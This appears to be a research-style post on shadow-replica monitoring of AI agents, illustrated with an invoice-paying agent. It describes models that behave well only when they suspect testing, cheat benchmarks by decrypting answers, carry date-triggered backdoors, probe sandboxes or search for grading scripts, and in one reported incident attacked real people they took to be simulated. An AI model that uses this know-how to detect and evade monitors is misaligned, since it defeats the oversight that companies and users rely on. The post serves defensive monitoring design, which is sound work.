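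Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them what the evaluation measured did make a difference, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects. This may be compatible with peralice's result, because the line peralice added also told the model what the benchmark measured. If so, a replica may still be a good guide to the deployed agent when its context only hints at a test, but may not be when its context reveals what the monitor is meant to detect.

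Researchers have also intervened inside a model to suppress its awareness of being tested. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, as quoted in a comment in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, reports that inhibiting one internal representation of being in a test moderately increased misaligned behaviour. Hobbhahn, of the research organisation Apollo Research, similarly reports in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) that covert behaviour rose when researchers removed this awareness and fell when they added it. Some of the models' good behaviour in tests therefore depended on their suspecting that they were being tested.

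An agent that recognises a test can also behave worse. In *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026), Anthropic describes cases in which the model recognised a web-search benchmark and decrypted its answers instead of finding them as intended. A replica that thought its invoices were a test might likewise look for the expected answer, which would make its decisions a poor check on those of the deployed agent.

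### The parallel with malware

Security researchers have worked on a version of this problem for decades. Some malicious programs check whether they are running on an analyst's machine and, if so, crash, stall or imitate harmless software. According to Aonzo and colleagues, researchers call such a check a red pill and an attempt to disguise the analyst's machine a blue pill, after the film *The Matrix*. Analysts often compare a program's behaviour on their own machine with its behaviour on a real one, much as a monitor compares a shadow replica with the deployed agent.

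Their experience gives two reasons for caution. First, a program may also hide its behavior on the real machine, but more subtly, so the live trace isn't necessarily a reliable reference. Second, the same action can be harmless or harmful. Uploading files, for example, could be a backup or a theft. A clerk who examines a divergence has the same difficulty judging an unusual but plausible payment.

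The parallel is weaker for motives and clues. Malware has an author who intends harm, while Aonzo and colleagues say that agents are not inherently malicious. They also say that much of the evidence comes from preliminary, controlled studies. Malware usually looks for technical signs of an analyst's machine. An agent can also draw conclusions from the meaning of what it reads, such as a supplier's story that doesn't make sense, and two runs may reach different conclusions from the same clue.

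Malware can also wait for a trigger unrelated to being observed. Aonzo and colleagues cite researchers who trained language models to behave normally until the prompt stated a different year, and this behaviour survived safety training. A shadow replica would not expose such a model, because both copies receive the same date and change their behaviour together. Changing only the replica's date might expose it, but the company would have to suspect that the date was the trigger.

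### Realistic replicas

Making the sandbox more realistic gives the replica fewer clues, but it also changes what the comparison can find. Suppose an agent misbehaves whenever it takes its situation to be real. Let $r$ be the chance that the deployed agent does so and $s$ the chance that the replica does. If the copies judge independently, exactly one of them misbehaves with probability

$$r(1-s) + s(1-r)$$

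OpenAI's figures give a rough illustration if we treat each judge's answer as what the agent would have believed. On that assumption, the deployed agent takes 94.6% of its work to be real. The table compares two replicas. One gets replayed conversations, and the other runs in a sandbox as recognisable as a traditional test, which the model takes to be real only 1% of the time.

| Replica's surroundings | Both misbehave | Only one misbehaves | Neither does |
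|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed conversations | 90% | 10% | 0.3% |
| A recognisable test | 1% | 94% | 5% |

The unrealistic sandbox produces far more divergences, because the replica behaves well in it while the deployed agent misbehaves. In the realistic sandbox, both copies usually misbehave, so comparing them doesn't reveal the problem, but the replica's own trace contains the harmful act.

A company that improves its sandbox therefore needs to inspect the replica's actions as well as compare them with the deployed agent's. A rule against paying more than the purchase order allows would catch the inflated bills even when both copies act the same way. If the replica runs slightly ahead, the company can apply the rule to its actions before the deployed agent pays. For subtler faults, someone has to recognise that the action is wrong, which removes the main advantage of having a second copy.

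### Concealed and random roles

The company could also run two identical copies on each invoice and have a small program outside both choose at random which copy's actions take effect. Neither copy would hold the bank credentials, and both would get the same kind of confirmation after a payment.

If only one copy misbehaves on an invoice, the two copies diverge, and there is an even chance that the misbehaving copy is the one whose actions take no effect. The comparison still won't detect an agent that misbehaves in both roles. The company must also give both copies the same memory of each invoice afterwards, because a copy that remembers making a payment the ledger doesn't show could infer that it had been the replica.

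Assigning roles at random also makes it possible to test whether the copies can tell which role they have. If they can't, the replica should be the more cautious copy in about 190 of 380 divergences, with a standard deviation of about 10. A count of 230 would be about four standard deviations above that, and something would probably be revealing the roles. This test can detect a general shift in caution, but one misbehaving run a day would barely affect it. Nobody appears to have published a trial of random roles.

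### Varied sandboxes, probing and unannounced repeats

Aonzo and colleagues recommend running the same tasks in several versions of the test environment, with different tools, logging and delays, and reporting the worst result. An agent that recognizes tests by a single clue may then behave differently when that clue is missing. But ordinary agents also react to how their tools present results, so each version needs its own baseline. If each of five versions has a 5% rate of benign divergence, and the divergences are independent, at least one will diverge on about 23% of sound runs. Reporting the worst result therefore makes more sense for a periodic test than for every invoice.

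They also suggest treating it as a warning sign when an agent examines its environment in ways the task doesn't require, such as repeatedly checking timing or system properties. Hobbhahn reports that models have searched for grading scripts during tests. This signal could be useful at the invoice company, whose agent has little reason to inspect the computer it runs on, but a coding agent may make the same checks during ordinary debugging. An agent that recognises a test from the wording of its task doesn't need to examine anything, so a lack of probing offers little reassurance. Limiting each agent's access to what its job requires reduces its opportunity to probe and the harm a misjudgement can do.

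Unannounced repeats make it harder for an agent to behave well only when it expects a check. The company could rerun randomly chosen old invoices, or mix invoices with known answers into a normal day's work. Invoices with known answers can expose an agent that misbehaves in both roles, but they must closely resemble the rest of the day's invoices, and the company must intercept any resulting payments.

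Developers can limit what models know about oversight. In *Models probably should not know so much about how we train and evaluate them*, Cam (2026) proposes removing details of specific tests and monitoring systems from training data, but says the case rests heavily on intuition and conceptual arguments. A company that rents its model can't change the training data, but it can keep descriptions of its own monitor out of the files the agent reads.

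*Plan B for Alignment* (Brazilek and Ornament, 2026) proposes making real deployment look more like a test, the reverse of building a realistic sandbox. The aim is to keep an agent that behaves well unless it is sure its actions are real from ever being sure. This could restrain an agent that fears being caught, but it could encourage one that thinks nothing in a simulation matters. In the UK AISI incident, Mythos 5 attacked real people, and in later recreations it frequently took them to be simulated. Hsu and Arnesen's six models also made worse safety decisions in tests than in real use. An operator should therefore hide the replica's role without suggesting to the deployed agent that its own work might be simulated.
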